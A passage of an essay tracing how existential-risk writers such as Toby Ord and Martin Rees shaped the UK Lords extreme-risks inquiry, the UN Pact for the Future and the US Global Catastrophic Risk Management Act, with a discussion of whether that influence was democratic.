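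Rees had been publishing such warnings since 2003. During that time officials ranked a pandemic among the gravest risks, but they expected it to be influenza and thought other new diseases might kill up to 100 people. In July 2019 the government suspended the ministerial subcommittee that dealt with such threats. The inquiry came only after Covid-19 had shown how badly prepared the country was. Rees's books may have given him the standing to ask for it, but the pandemic probably explains why the Lords agreed.

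There is better evidence that a book influenced one member, Lord Clement-Jones. In a speech recorded by Parallel Parliament, he said that Rees's writing, especially *On the Future*, had encouraged him to join the committee. He had hoped to examine existential risks from new technologies such as AI, but found that officials rarely looked more than two years ahead. He also cited MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and hoped the Treasury would take note. Politicians rarely credit a popular book so plainly with influencing their actions, though the only action he attributed to Rees's book was joining the committee.

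The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) describes a secretive system that neglected unlikely disasters. The government kept a classified list of about 130 risks, and chose them by their chance of happening within two years. The chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, told the committee that with a two-year outlook "you get the wrong answer". Spread evenly over the century, Ord's estimate of one in 30 for engineered pandemics is about one in 1,500 over two years, which is easy to overlook beside floods and power cuts. Over 15 years it is about one in 200.

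The committee wanted a five-year outlook, with a 15-year assessment for the most serious and least likely risks. In its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), the Cabinet Office agreed to look up to five years ahead where appropriate, but considered many malicious risks too uncertain to assess beyond two years. A terrorist attack with an engineered germ would presumably fall under that exception.

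### From Ord's table to the government's reply

Ord also sent evidence to the inquiry, so readers can trace his estimates from the book into Parliament. He was already known in government. Six years before *The Precipice*, he and Beckstead had contributed a chapter, *Managing existential risk from emerging technologies* (2014), to the chief scientific adviser's annual report.

In *Three lines of defence*, Ord reproduced the book's whole risk table as an annex and noted that the figures were rough personal estimates and that other experts would differ. His opening summary gave the one-in-six figure, "very roughly", and named pandemics, extreme climate change, nuclear conflict and AI as sources of the danger. Climate change and nuclear war hardly affect that total, but a hurried reader might have thought all four mattered about equally.

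He proposed a system that large companies use to manage risk:

1. Eight small units inside government departments would handle particular dangers, such as AI, biological threats and failures of the electricity grid.
2. A deputy national security adviser, with an office of eleven people including the adviser, would make sure that the departments did their work.
3. An independent institute with a staff of 13 would check the results and recommend improvements.

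The whole system would cost £8.26 million a year, half for staff and offices and half for the first projects. That is tiny for a national government, but Ord reported that philanthropists might still contribute about £5 million.

The committee and the government each changed the plan, or arrived at a different one.

| | Ord's evidence | Lords committee, 2021 | Government, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
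| Person in charge | Deputy national security adviser for extreme risks | Chief risk officer | Head of resilience |
| Outside scrutiny | Independent institute | Independent office with an expert council | No new independent body |
| Money | £8.26 million a year | A spending target for resilience | Agreement in principle to invest, with no target |

The committee's proposal resembles Ord's. Both would make one senior person responsible for extreme risks and have outsiders check the work. But the committee credits other witnesses when it argues for an independent office, including the former minister Oliver Letwin and the statistician David Spiegelhalter. Several people seem to have reached the same obvious idea, and Ord may have reinforced it.

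The committee did not adopt Ord's concept of existential risk. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues had explained to the committee how CSER, the Cambridge centre that Rees helped to found, classifies extreme, global catastrophic and existential risks. The committee wrote its own definition of an extreme risk, as an event that would cause widespread damage and compromise the government's strategic objectives. That definition covers a long power cut as well as human extinction, and it does not mention permanence. A minister could therefore act on extreme risks, as the committee defined them, without doing anything about the dangers Ord ranks highest.

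### What Britain did next

The government accepted most of the committee's recommendations, at least in principle, and rejected two, including one to pay volunteers for days of work they missed in an emergency. It restored a ministerial subcommittee, and in December 2022 it published a resilience framework that promised a head of resilience, a training academy and a yearly statement to Parliament.

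Ministers said they had already identified many of these improvements. They had promised a national resilience strategy in March 2021, nine months before the committee reported. In a debate reprinted by Parallel Parliament (2023), one committee member answered that their claim was "easily said", because neither ministers nor officials had seemed to treat the problems as urgent when they gave evidence. Both sides could be right, since Covid-19 would have forced some reform anyway and the inquiry probably made it faster and more specific.

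Progress has been slow, partly because the House of Lords dissolved the committee on the day it published its report, so nobody on it had the job of pressing for change. A year later, Baroness Chapman, for the opposition, was still asking when the academy would open, according to Parallel Parliament. It opened in April 2025. When the official Covid-19 inquiry recommended an independent statutory body for emergency planning in July 2024, Britain still lacked one, more than two years after the Lords had asked for something similar.

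The experts also lost one of their main institutions when Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024. Bostrom ran the institute, and Ord worked there. In 2021 Penny Mordaunt, the minister responsible for resilience, had said the government needed to follow the work of groups like the institute, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*. She did not name either man's book.

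### What survived negotiation at the United Nations

Ord also advised the UN. In December 2020 the UN Development Programme included a short signed essay by him on existential risk in its *Human Development Report*. The programme's staff could publish the essay without the agreement of the UN's 193 member governments.

In September 2021 the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, went further in *Our Common Agenda*, a report on the organisation's future. He called for work to identify "extreme, catastrophic and existential risks", and made several proposals:

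- an emergency platform that would start automatically in a major global crisis
- a regular report on global risks
- a special envoy for future generations
- a declaration on future generations

After negotiating over these ideas for three years, governments adopted the Pact for the Future in September 2024, with a Declaration on Future Generations attached. The final texts kept more of the language than of the proposed institutions. The Pact's opening warns of "rising catastrophic and existential risks", but governments would not accept a platform that starts automatically. They asked Guterres only to work out procedures for convening one, with no permanent body. The Declaration takes note of the proposed envoy without creating the post. Although neither document is legally binding, Russia tried to add a late amendment against interference in countries' domestic affairs. The Assembly voted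 143 to 7 not to consider it.

The word "existential" in the Pact is also weak evidence that diplomats had adopted Ord's idea. Leaders of low-lying island states have long called climate change an existential threat because the sea may cover their countries, whereas Ord uses the word for risks to humanity's long-term potential. Concern for future generations is even older. The UN Charter of 1945 opens with a promise to save "succeeding generations" from war, and UNESCO adopted a declaration on future generations in 1997. Longtermist writers probably helped put extinction on the list of subjects, but much of the rest would have been there without them.

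The UN published its first global risk report in 2025. Governments will review the Declaration at the Assembly session that begins in September 2028. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will decide how hard to push before the review.

### The American law

The United States is the only one of these cases where legislators wrote existential risk into law. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in June 2022, and Congress passed it that December as part of the annual defence bill. The Act defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. This definition excludes the permanent tyrannies and unrecoverable collapses that Ord and Bostrom also count as existential risks, though the Act covers lesser global catastrophes separately.

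The Act mainly requires the Department of Homeland Security and its emergency agency, FEMA, to assess within a year how serious these risks will be over the next 30 years, write a plan for protecting civilians in a catastrophe, and test the plan in an exercise. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, produced the assessment for them and published it in October 2024, about ten months late. It covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND's researchers judged that asteroids and volcanoes pose a roughly constant risk, while the other four are becoming more dangerous. That agrees with Ord's broad claim that human activity now threatens humanity more than nature does, but it doesn't support his particular numbers.

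An assessment improves safety only if officials use it in their planning, and it is unclear how far FEMA has got with the plan or the exercise. In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered that states, local governments and individuals take more responsibility for preparing for disasters, although a state such as Texas, which can prepare for a hurricane, can do little by itself about a nuclear winter. The order did not repeal the Act, but it runs counter to its approach.

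*What We Owe the Future* cannot have prompted the Act, because it came out two months after the senators introduced their bill. *The Precipice* could have, since it had been on sale for two years and its vocabulary is similar to the Act's. But the term "existential risk" had been in the academic literature since 2002, and Covid-19, which had killed about a million Americans by 2022, had already given senators a reason to plan for catastrophes.

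### Influence without public debate

Some researchers in the field worried about how it was gaining this influence. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp called for a more diverse field and more democratic ways of making its policy recommendations. They were criticising their own colleagues, as Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute and Kemp at CSER.

Three of the twelve members of the Lords inquiry committee declared links to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which announced that its founder was on the committee and that two of its staff gave evidence. Ord's offer is more troubling, because private donors would have helped to pay for bodies that advised the government on the dangers those donors already cared about. Ord added that about 20 people had expressed interest in leading or working in these bodies. An institute funded and staffed this way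 might well do good work, but it would be poorly placed to tell the government that its founders had exaggerated the risk.

A defender of these authors can reply that they did all this openly. Ord's evidence, including the costs, is on Parliament's website. The committee took oral evidence from 85 people. Only a handful were from the two institutes, and three of the others were novelists. Ministers then rejected or postponed the most ambitious proposals. Governments also depend on small groups of specialists for most technical subjects, and after 2020 it would be hard to argue that they had listened too much to people who warned about pandemics.

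Ord and his colleagues lobbied openly. Ord and Mercer (2021) published their recommendations under their own names in *Future Proof*, and UnHerd (2021) reported their argument that Covid-19, like the Second World War, had created a rare opportunity to build new institutions. But publishing a proposal doesn't start a public debate about it. Experts on viruses or AI have no special authority to decide how much to spend on reducing a small chance of extinction when hospitals need the money now, because that is a question about values.

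The committee wanted more openness, so it asked for a yearly debate in both Houses of Parliament, a regular public brochure modelled on Sweden's, and publication of most of the classified risk assessment. The government agreed to share as much of the assessment as possible. In August 2023 it published a fuller public version, so outsiders can at least dispute its estimates.
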